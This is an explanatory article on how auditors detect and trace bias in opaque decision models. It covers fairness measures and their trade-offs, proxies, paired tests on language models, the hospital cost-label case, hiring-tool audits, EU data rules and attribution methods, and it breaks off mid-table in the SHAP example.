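# Finding the Source of Bias in Opaque AI Models, and Whether Retraining Removes It

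## What bias in a decision model is and where it comes from

A decision model is a computer program that takes facts about a person and returns a score or a verdict. Employers use such models to sort job applications, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, and public agencies to select benefit claims for checking. A model is biased when it treats people differently, or makes mistakes about them at different rates, depending on a characteristic such as race, sex or age that should not affect the decision. These characteristics are usually called protected attributes because anti-discrimination law covers many of them. Auditors can often establish bias from a model's inputs and outputs alone. Finding the cause is harder because in many modern models nobody can follow the steps from input to decision. Unless auditors know the cause, they can't easily tell whether a correction has removed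 the bias or moved it somewhere less visible.

### How a model learns, and why people cannot read it

Most decision models now come from machine learning, in which developers collect past cases and have a program derive the rule from them instead of writing it themselves. Each case has inputs, such as years of experience or blood pressure, and a label, which is the recorded outcome the model is to predict. Training begins with a formula that contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. The training program runs the cases through the formula, compares the results with the labels and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the total error. It repeats this until the error stops falling. The trained model usually produces a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which the score counts as a yes.

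This training procedure does not distinguish a qualification from a coincidence. It adjusts the weights to reflect any pattern that helps predict the label, because doing so lowers the error. It also trains the model to predict the label itself, which may differ from what the model's users care about.

A person can read a formula that has ten inputs and one weight for each. A neural network passes its inputs through many layers of weighted sums, and large networks have billions of weights. A single weight rarely corresponds to anything a person would call a reason. A model is opaque when people cannot trace how it gets from input to decision, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret.

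### Like cases, and equal mistakes

One definition of bias is treating similar cases differently, as when an employer rejects one of two applicants who have the same qualifications and differ only in sex. The difficulty is deciding which cases are similar. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) explains two relevant doctrines in American law. Disparate treatment concerns decisions made with a discriminatory purpose, while disparate impact concerns rules that burden a protected group without justification, regardless of intent. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion. The requirement sharply limited which Black employees could qualify and had little to do with job performance. Comparing only employees with the same schooling would have shown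 a smaller gap, even though the schooling requirement was what excluded Black employees.

Jung and colleagues measured how much this choice matters, using 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked white pedestrians in 44% of stops, Black pedestrians in 57% and Hispanic pedestrians in 58%. The gap shrank to 3 or 4 percentage points among people who matched on everything the officers had written down, but it was about 15 points among people with the same estimated chance of carrying a weapon. Matching on everything in the officers' forms hides part of the gap because the forms include items such as "furtive movements", which correlate with race but predict weapons poorly. The risk estimates are imperfect, since nobody knows what officers would have found on the people they did not frisk. But the gap remained large even when the team let the true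 risks differ from the estimates by half the average rate of finding a weapon.

The other idea of bias concerns mistakes. A model that never sees race gives identical outputs for identical inputs, so in one sense it treats like cases alike, but it may still be wrong about one group far more often than another. A group error gap is the difference between two groups in how often a model makes a given kind of mistake, and it can be measured for several kinds.

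### Four measures from one table

Suppose an office uses a model to flag benefit claims for investigation. It handles 800 claims from group A and 800 from group B, and afterwards it learns which claims really contained an error. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | A: claim has an error | A: claim is in order | B: claim has an error | B: claim is in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 280 | 70 | 112 | 28 |
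| Not flagged | 120 | 330 | 48 | 612 |
| Total | 400 | 400 | 160 | 640 |

A table like this, which sets a model's decisions against the true answers, is a confusion table. Four measures come straight from it.

| Measure | How to compute it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged claims ÷ all claims | 350/800 = 43.75% | 140/800 = 17.5% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | flagged claims in order ÷ all claims in order | 70/400 = 17.5% | 28/640 ≈ 4.4% |
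| False negative rate (FNR) | missed errors ÷ all claims with an error | 120/400 = 30% | 48/160 = 30% |
| Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV) | flagged claims with an error ÷ all flagged claims | 280/350 = 80% | 112/140 = 80% |

For the investigators, this model works equally well in both groups. Four in five flags are correct in each group, and the model misses the same share of errors in both. But an honest claimant has a 17.5% chance of being needlessly investigated in group A, compared with 4.4% in group B.

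American employment law has a test for selection rates called the four-fifths rule. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), there is evidence of adverse impact when an employer selects members of a protected group less than 80% as often as members of the group that fares best. The rule compares rates of good outcomes, which here means the share of claims that pass without investigation. That share is 56% in group A and 83% in group B, a ratio of 0.68, so the model would fail the test.

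### What cannot be equal at the same time

One might hope to keep the equal precision and the equal false negative rate and simply repair the false positive rate. Arithmetic rules it out. Precision fixes how many false flags come with each correct one: at 80%, one for every four. The number of correct flags is the number of claims with an error times the share of them that the model catches. Multiplying the two gives the number of false flags, and dividing by the number of claims in order gives the false positive rate. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put this into one line, where p is the group's base rate, the share of its members for whom the true answer is yes:

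FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Group A has a base rate of 50%, so its false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.7 = 17.5%. Group B has a base rate of 20%, so its false positive rate is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.7, or about 4.4%. Only the first factor, the odds of a yes, differs between the groups. It is four times as high in group A, so the false positive rate is too.

If two groups have different base rates and the model catches at least some of the true cases in each, then precision, false negative rate and false positive rate cannot all be equal across the groups, unless precision is 100%, meaning the model makes no false positives. If the base rates are equal, all three measures can be equal too. Groups A and B have different base rates, so a model with a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 30% in both would have a precision of 87.5% in group A and about 64% in group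 B, and a flag would be less likely to be correct in group B.

Chouldechova's own case was COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were true in the Florida data. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants. Given those rates, equal precision and equal false negative rates would alone make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was larger because the score also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. Equalising the false positive rates while keeping precision equal would have meant missing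 around 70% of Black reoffenders.

The rule is stricter for scores than for yes-or-no flags. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions: calibration (among people with a score of 0.6, 60% turn out positive, in each group), equal average scores across groups for people who turn out positive, and equal average scores across groups for people who turn out negative. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Scores allow fewer exceptions than flags because calibration covers everyone, whereas precision covers only the people above the threshold. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a panel of human judges.

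Equal selection rates also conflict with the other fairness criteria when base rates differ. A group with base rate p has a selection rate of p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their selection rates can match only when the model flags true and false cases at the same rate, which makes it useless. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that many studies report only selection rates when true outcomes are unknown, and that a difference in base rates can then make their results misleading. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove more generally that when base rates differ, an informative but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of three conditions: equal score distributions overall, equal score distributions among people with the same outcome, and scores that mean the same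 in both groups. They also show that if the two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass any finite set of such tests and still fail another.

How much this matters in practice depends on how exact the equality must be. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which researchers who accepted small gaps found plenty of models that were roughly fair on several of the conflicting measures. This is compatible with the theorems. Smola and Smola derive the best available trade-off and find that it gets worse as the base rates move apart, so being roughly fair on several measures is much easier when two groups' base rates differ by a few percentage points than when they differ as much as those of A and B.

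There is a further catch: the base rate itself comes from recorded labels.

Chouldechova notes that American police clear 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have done so. If the police catch one group more often than another, part of the gap in recorded base rates comes from that difference in detection. Bias can also remain after the recorded rates are equalized. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a hiring experiment by Sariola and colleagues (2026), who resampled the data until the base rates matched. The usual measures then showed parity, but a check against audit-study data still found a disparity of about 10%.

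### Where bias can enter

Labels are one of several places where bias can enter a model. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) identified a source of harm at each stage of a model's life, from data collection to daily use. Their categories, slightly rearranged, give six places where bias can enter.

- Who is in the data. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, came from the United States and 2.1% from India, and a classifier trained on it recognised bridegrooms less well in pictures from India or Pakistan.
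- The label. Arrests stand in for crimes, so a group that the police watch more closely looks more criminal; in the same way some hospital models predict the cost of a patient's care in place of the need for it, a case that *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* uses to illustrate label bias.
- The inputs. A lender's model that uses the length of a credit history is also using a rough measure of age.
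- The training goal. A model that minimises average error over all patients fits one formula to everyone, although HbA1c, a blood marker for diabetes, differs in complex ways between ethnic groups and between the sexes.
- The threshold. If many members of one group score between 0.5 and 0.6, moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6 excludes mostly them.
- The use of the output. Courts have used scores built to predict reoffending to help decide how long a sentence should be.

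Suresh and Guttag have two further categories that are not tied to any one of these points. Historical bias is present even when the data are accurate. In 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500 companies, and better measurement cannot settle whether an image search for "CEO" should reproduce that figure, because that is a question about values. Evaluation bias lets a faulty model pass its tests. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the faces in two common test collections, so commercial face-analysis systems could do badly on them with almost no effect on their published results. A later version of the framework, which *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) summarises, adds "learning bias" for modelling choices that widen performance gaps between groups.

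### Why removing the protected attribute is not enough

Deleting race or sex from the inputs, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, fails to remove bias because other inputs can be proxies, meaning that they carry information about a protected attribute. If the label correlates with group membership, and other inputs reveal group membership, training will use those inputs. The welfare model that Amsterdam tested, which Lighthouse Reports analysed, had 15 inputs. None was a protected attribute, but the model's designers knew that some might still act as proxies.

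A proxy can be a single input, such as a surname, or a combination of inputs that individually reveal little about the protected attribute. To measure their combined strength, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, train a second classifier to predict the attribute from the inputs that remain after it is deleted. The more accurate the predictions, the less the deletion has done to keep information about the attribute from the decision model.

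Anonymised résumés can still reveal an applicant's ethnicity and gender. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested this by adding cultural markers to such résumés. When the applicant's languages were listed, ethnicity could be recovered with an F1 score (an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1) of about 0.97 or higher. Without any markers, the score fell to 0.13. Gender was revealed mainly by hobbies and extracurricular activities. The experiment does not show whether deleting the languages would be enough to hide ethnicity, because every résumé with markers included languages, so the other markers were never tested on their own. *Beyond the Name* (2026) raises this objection to fixed-order designs and tests nine language models on 620 résumés to find out what ordinary prose still reveals.

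Some proxies are invisible to people. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports that standard networks can learn to predict a patient's race from X-rays and other scans, though human experts know of no obvious sign of race in them. A reviewer who checks a list of inputs for suspicious ones would not catch such a proxy.

Averages can also miss a proxy. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, gives the example of a yes-or-no input that is "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for a few people inside it. The input's overall correlation with the group may be weak, but anyone with a "yes" is certain to be a member, and a flexible model can act on that value. Sharma therefore looks for the range of values in each input that reveals the most about membership. The test also adjusts for the size of the group. Suppose a rule counts an input as a proxy only when at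 least 95% of the people in some range of values belong to the group. If the group is half the population, those values must be at least 19 times as common inside the group as outside it. If the group is 3% of the population, they must be about 614 times as common, so the rule would nearly always miss proxies for small minorities.

Deleting every proxy can also remove relevant information, because the same input may be both a proxy and a legitimate reason for a decision. Jung and colleagues give the example of home ZIP codes, which track race closely in segregated cities but may still carry information relevant to a decision. Credit history presents a similar problem, and Sharma suggests capping its recorded length, which hides the applicant's age while keeping some of the information the lender needs.

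Proxies do the most harm when the training labels are also biased. Ceccon and colleagues deliberately biased the training data in seven datasets, five of tables and two of medical images, and left the test data unchanged. They removed some or all members of the disadvantaged group, or changed a share of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and they varied the strength of the proxies. Removing group members mattered less than the literature had led them to expect, while combining biased labels with proxies could be far worse. The likely reason is that good proxies let a model distinguish the groups, so the bad labels can mainly affect predictions for the group whose labels are wrong. Without such proxies, the effect is spread over everyone. The finding is limited because the team treated the original labels as correct, although those labels are disputed in some of the datasets,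 including COMPAS.

### Detecting, locating and removing

Suresh and Guttag describe two hypothetical engineers. One has built a smile detector that misses more smiles on women's faces. She collects more pictures of women, and the gap narrows because the original data had too few of them. Her colleague has a model that rates job candidates. It was trained on ratings by human assessors, and it seldom rates women as suitable. He also collects many more records of women, but nothing changes because the assessors underrated women and the new records have the same kind of label.

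Both engineers had detected a bias, meaning they had found a gap on a stated measure. Detection requires the model's decisions, each person's group and, for error rates, the true outcomes, but no one has to look inside the model. Locating the bias means finding its source, which is the part of the data, the training goal, the model or its use that would remove the bias if someone changed it. This is a claim about cause and effect, and noticing that women are scarce in the data does not establish it. Only a new measurement after the change can show whether the bias has been removed. The second engineer was right that there was a bias but wrong about its source, and he found out because his remedy failed. A company can also close a gap by shifting a threshold and never learn what produced it.

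A bias may also have a source at several levels at once. For example, a firm might train a hiring network on old ratings from managers who marked women down. The network learns an internal feature that responds to signs that an applicant is a woman, perhaps a break for parental leave, and lowers her score. The firm then sets its interview threshold at 0.6, just above many of the women's scores. The ratings, the feature and the threshold can each fairly be called the source of the bias, since changing any of them would narrow the gap between men's and women's interview rates.

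Each of the three repairs has limits. Lowering the threshold selects more women but doesn't change the scores, so a woman still ranks below an equally good man. Switching off the feature leaves other proxies in the inputs, and further training on the same ratings may recreate it. Correcting the ratings addresses the bias closest to its source, but it has no effect until the firm retrains the network, and someone has to know what the ratings should have been.

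## Testing a model from outside

An auditor who cannot read a model's weights can still experiment on it by recording its output for a chosen input, changing one thing in the input and running the model again. Some questions of cause and effect are easier to settle for models than for people, because a model can be run on the second version with no memory of the first, whereas a recruiter who has already seen an application cannot judge a second copy afresh.

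### The paired test

In a paired test, the auditor gives the model two inputs that differ only in a signal of a protected attribute, such as a first name, and compares the outputs. *Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025) describes a large paired test run with UWV, the Dutch agency for employment and social security. The researchers tested two older OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, in five steps.

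1. Write the cases. They adapted 70 short texts from an earlier dataset. Each describes a request, for instance for a loan, a work visa or welfare, gives arguments for and against it, and asks whether to approve it.
2. Choose the signal. They filled each text with an age (25, 45 or 65), a sex and one of six backgrounds. One version stated the sex and background outright, and four others only hinted at them through a name.
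3. Hold everything else fixed. The rest of the wording stayed the same, and they turned off the randomness in the model's answers.
4. Record a number as well as a verdict. The model had to answer "Yes" or "No", and they recorded the probability it gave to "Yes". Two people may both get a "Yes" although the probability is 95% for one and 70% for the other.
5. Average over the cases. A regression compared each group with a 65-year-old European-American man, allowing for the fact that some requests are easier to approve than others.

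Two languages and six wordings of the instruction brought the total to 151,200 prompts. When the English text stated the person's background, GPT-4o's probability of answering "Yes" to a typical request was about 88% for the reference man and 91% for an otherwise identical African-American man. The difference was about half as large when only a name indicated the person's background. Stating that the person was a woman also raised the probability slightly, but using a woman's name had almost no effect.

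If f is the model, x is the rest of the application, and a and b are two names, the effect of changing the name from b to a is f(x, a) − f(x, b). Researchers can run the model on both versions of the application, and since only the name differs, it must have caused any difference in the output. This difference is the total effect of the name change, which includes everything the change does between input and output. A medical trial can't measure a drug's effect on one patient this way, because each patient either gets the drug or doesn't, so researchers have to compare different patients.

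It does not show which path inside the model carries that effect. A name may suggest ethnicity, social class, or age, since names go in and out of fashion, and any of these could produce the same difference in output. Sometimes an auditor can isolate one path by splitting the task. Huijzer and Chen also had the models summarise the texts, deleted the words that revealed the person's group, and then asked for a decision based on the summary. Any remaining gap had to come from what the summary included and how it was phrased. They found little difference between groups, apart from an effect of age for GPT-3.5 in English. This method works only when the path runs through text that the auditor can intercept.

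The result also depends on the model and the test cases. Huijzer and Chen cite one earlier study in which GPT-4 discriminated against African-American and Moroccan names on résumés, and another in which Claude 2 favoured minority groups. Some biases appear only in realistic prompts, so short templates can miss them. Even a clear result from a paired test doesn't show where the bias came from, such as unfair ratings or a shortage of women in the training data.

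### Dividing a gap into its causes

A paired test measures the effect of one signal, while the gap between two groups' average scores usually has several causes. Researchers who use causal models divide such a gap into three parts. The direct effect is the protected attribute's own effect on the decision. The indirect effect passes through something the attribute influences, such as work experience. The spurious part comes from a factor that is associated with the attribute and affects the decision but is not caused by the attribute.

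Suppose a firm's model starts every applicant at 40 points. It adds 3 points for each year of experience and 10 points for applying to the southern office, and it subtracts 4 points if the application shows that the applicant is a woman. Women in this trade have two years less experience on average because they take more leave to raise children. More men apply to the southern office, simply because of where the firm advertised. (The numbers are invented.)

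| | Men | Women | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Sex shown in the application | 0 | −4 | 4 (direct) |
| Experience | 8 years: 24 | 6 years: 18 | 6 (indirect) |
| Southern office | 60% apply there: 6 | 40% apply there: 4 | 2 (spurious) |
| Average score | 70 | 58 | 12 |

If an auditor changed only the words that reveal an applicant's sex, the score would move by 4 points. That is the total effect of those words on the model, but only a third of the 12-point gap between men and women. Hiding the words would remove those 4 points and leave the other 8. Reducing the 6 points for experience would require a different way of measuring what applicants can do, and comparing applicants only within each office would remove the last 2.

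The parts add up here because the model only adds and subtracts. If it instead gave women 2 points for each year of experience and men 3, the two missing years would lower the score by 6 points at the men's rate or 4 at the women's, and the analyst would have to choose which to report.

A harder problem is that the division depends on a diagram of what causes what, which cannot be worked out from the model's outputs alone. If women avoided the southern office because it had a reputation for turning them away, the office's 2 points would count as an indirect effect of sex, even though every number in the table would stay the same. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023), points out that methods of this kind take the diagram as known and rely on someone to sort its paths into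 fair and unfair ones.

### Can sex or race change alone?

The hiring example treats sex as one item on a form, which could change while everything else stayed the same or changed as a result. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) reject this approach, objecting that causal models of fairness assume a sex or racial group is just a set of people who share a trait. In their view, sex is a social status, and much of what the causal diagrams show as its effects is part of that status. A career break for children, and how employers interpret it, would be an example. If they are right, "the same applicant, but a man, with everything else equal" does not describe any definite person.

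The same difficulty arises for race. The blog post quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who says the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race had been different and everything else the same. Critics reply that this reduces race to skin colour. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* reviews the philosophical literature and concludes that most social categories may not allow this kind of imagined change, and that using it to judge fairness can create more problems than it solves.

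The objection weakens the three-way division more than the paired test. An auditor can change only the name on a page, and the finding that one name scores 4 points lower than another holds whatever sex or race turns out to be. But it doesn't follow that 4 points is "the effect of being a woman". If career breaks are part of being a woman in that labour market, then separating the 4 direct points from the 6 indirect ones reflects a judgement about which differences an employer may hold against someone. Courts make such judgements openly, as the Supreme Court did in *Griggs* when it refused to treat a diploma requirement as neutral. An auditor can do something similar by testing several sets of changes, first the name alone and then the name with a career break, and reporting exactly what each set contained.

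### The health-cost case

Sometimes a model does not receive the attribute that a paired test would change. American hospitals have long used commercial scores to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex needs extra nurses and appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type cover about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a widely used one that did not take race as an input. A paired test on race would have found no difference, but they found a large racial bias and traced it to its source.

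The study used records from a large academic hospital on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. The researchers compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score, who should have been about equally ill if the score measured need equally well for both groups. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

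To estimate how many places Black patients lost because of this, the team simulated a fairer selection. They took a white patient just above the threshold and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients closest to the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

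After detecting the bias, the researchers looked at what the developer had trained the model to predict. The inputs were a year of insurance claims, and the label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. When the researchers compared spending instead of health, the bias almost disappeared. At the median score, spending in that following year was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. The score was calibrated for cost in both groups, so an auditor who checked it only against its own label would have passed it.

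The two results fit together because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons including problems with transport, work and childcare that keep poorer patients from seeking treatment, mistrust of the health system, and doctors who treat Black patients differently. The data can't show which of these reasons is right, but the explanation of the model's bias holds either way. If spending understates illness in one group, a model that predicts spending more accurately will also reproduce that error more closely.

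The researchers then tested this explanation by varying only the suspected cause, the label. They trained three models, each with a different label, in the same way on the same patients, again without race. They then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores among those they had kept out of training.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all spending in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
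|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7%. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding ill ones. The new share is well below the 46.5% in the simulation, partly because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, whereas a real model must predict them from the previous year's claims.

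Doctors, who had the final say on enrolment, corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the figure to 29.2%.

After the team contacted the manufacturer, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The team and the manufacturer then kept the same sample, inputs and training process, but replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Some of it may have remained because cost was still part of the label. The 84% figure comes from a trial run before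 any new version was in use, so it doesn't show how many more Black patients received care.

### Why the diagnosis worked

Obermeyer and colleagues did not need to read the model's weights, and they had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished. They had a measure of health that was independent of the label the model was trained to predict. Most auditors have only that label, which in this case hid the problem. The researchers also knew what the label was and had the kind of inputs the developer had used, so they could train comparable models and change only the label. They stress that this is rare, and that without the training data, the training goal and the method, outside researchers can only guess why a disparity arises.

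The study measured health by counting diagnoses, which probably understates illness among people with poor access to care, because doctors can record a chronic condition only in someone who comes to see them. That error would make the true gap larger than the measured one. The laboratory results also make it unlikely that diagnosis habits alone explain the gap.

### A hiring tool that passed in aggregate

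*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) has far more data about decisions and much less about outcomes. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. The records cover nearly 4.2 million applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in the pymetrics database. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and recruiters were unlikely to look at the rest.

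Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, so the tool passed the four-fifths rule, as the vendor's own researchers had earlier reported. But American guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues did so, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could test, which received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. They found adverse impact against Asian applicants in 5.3%, which received 14.7% of all applications from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended each group in those positions as often as the most favoured group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants.

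Pooling can hide such gaps because an advantage in one job offsets a disadvantage in another. Bana, a co-author, gave the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). With invented numbers, suppose a tool recommends 66% of Black and 55% of white applicants for warehouse work, and 40% and 60% for finance. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two jobs, the pooled rates are 53% and 57.5%, a ratio of 0.92. In finance alone, the ratio is 0.67.

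The results varied by occupation in the real data too.

| Occupation | Positions with adverse impact on Black applicants | Positions with adverse impact on Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 16.7% of 48 | 11.5% of 61 |
| Management | 14.7% of 34 | 0% of 36 |
| Business and finance | 13.9% of 115 | 7.1% of 140 |
| Office and administrative support | 7.3% of 41 | 4.7% of 43 |
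| Sales | 3.1% of 64 | 1.5% of 68 |

These figures include a correction for the number of positions tested, since some would fail by chance. Without it, the overall share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants would be 17.6%. More than half of the tested positions had no occupation code, so the comparison between occupations is rougher than the overall result.

Missing data are a more serious weakness. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four groups, and the team could test only positions for which at least 30 applicants had stated their race. The team expects that it undercounted adverse impact as a result, which is likely true of the number of people affected. But the rates themselves could be too high or too low if applicants who disclose their race tend to score differently from those who don't.

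Because the same model always gives the same score to the same game results, the researchers could also check what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, 939 of whom could be scored. Every one of them would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models. In this simulation, applicants had to try 25 models to bring the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Among real applicants who tried ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, more than chance would produce. In a résumé experiment on large American employers, by contrast, rejections were roughly independent.

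None of this shows where the racial gaps come from. The game results contain no names or colleges for an auditor to swap. The current employees used as good examples may have been mostly of one race, some game features may be proxies for race, or the applicants may have differed from the people on whom the vendor had checked its models. The last possibility could explain why gaps appeared even though pymetrics tries to remove adverse impact from every model before using it. The researchers also had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so they could calculate selection rates but not error rates, and they couldn't repeat the comparison that exposed the bias in the hospital score.

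### What an auditor needs

The access an auditor needs depends on the question.

| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Does this signal change the decision? | Permission to run the model on altered cases, and a signal that reaches the model |
| Do groups pass at different rates? | Real decisions for each position, with each person's group |
| Does the same score mean the same thing for both groups? | Scores, each person's group, and an outcome measured separately from the label |
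| Is the label the source? | The training inputs, the definition of the label, a better label and the means to retrain |

None of these tests requires the model's weights, but all except the first depend on records that usually only the owner has. Pymetrics shared its data voluntarily, under an agreement that did not let it edit or veto the research. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers. They also warn that official guidance on New York City's law on hiring algorithms appears to let vendors pool data from several employers, which made the gaps disappear in their own analysis. Even a well-designed audit is no longer valid once the model or its applicants change.

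The most sensitive item in the table is each person's group. European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. An employer that obeys the restriction may be unable to find out whether its model discriminates by ethnicity. To address this, Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally allowed the companies that develop high-risk systems, called "providers", to process such data to detect and correct bias. Van Bekkum (2025) analyses this rule in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*.

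The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, deleted that article and inserted a broader Article 4a. The new permission also covers companies and agencies that use high-risk systems, and the developers and users of other AI systems. It applies only where the processing is strictly necessary. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the Commission had proposed plain "necessity" and that Parliament and the member states raised the standard. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also secure the data, record why it needed them and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

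Synthetic data will often be enough for a paired test with invented applicants. It would not have been enough in the hospital case, because nobody could have invented accurate records without already knowing how race, illness and spending were related. Article 4a should therefore permit a hospital to run that kind of analysis on its own records. But Article 4a does not require the users of a system to look for bias, and the date from which developers of high-risk hiring systems must do so has moved from August 2026 to December 2027.

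Article 4a also forbids organisations from sending the sensitive data to other parties or giving them access to it. In the United States, pymetrics gave university researchers data on applicants' ethnic origin. Read literally, a vendor could not rely on Article 4a to do the same. The researchers would need another legal basis, such as the rules on scientific research in data protection law, or would have to send the vendor their code to run and receive only the totals.

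## Explanations of single decisions and what they miss

An explanation method starts from a single decision, rather than a comparison of groups, and divides the model's output among the inputs. It might show that a loan applicant lost 8 points for missed payments and 2 for a low income. Researchers call each share an attribution. If a postcode or surname has one of the largest attributions, an auditor has an obvious place to start looking for the source of a bias.

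### Three ways to divide up a decision

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which approximates the opaque model near a single case with a simple one. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a picture, and runs the opaque model on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original, and the weights in that sum are the explanation. In symbols, it looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L is the error of g against the opaque model f on the copies, π measures how close each copy is to the original, and Ω is a penalty for using many inputs.

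LIME can expose a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but should not influence the decision. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that labeled newsgroup posts as Christian or atheist and was right on 94% of the posts kept out of training. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were atheist. The classifier was right on only 57% of web pages about the same two subjects.

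The second method, the Shapley value, comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among the players who produced it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to models under the name SHAP. In an invented example, a lender's model starts at 40 points, adds 1 point for each £1,000 of yearly income and subtracts 5 for each missed payment. If the applicant's postcode is in a district called North, it also subtracts 12 points, and 6 more for each missed payment after the first. An applicant from North who earns £28,000 and has missed two payments scores 40. A reference applicant from elsewhere who earns £30,000 and has missed one payment scores 65.

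To explain the 25-point difference, the method switches the inputs from the reference values to the applicant's values one at a time. The order matters, because moving to North costs more points once the second missed payment is there. The Shapley value therefore averages over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs other than i, and v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have the reference values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For postcode, the sum has four terms.

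| Already switched | Score before switching postcode | Score after | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
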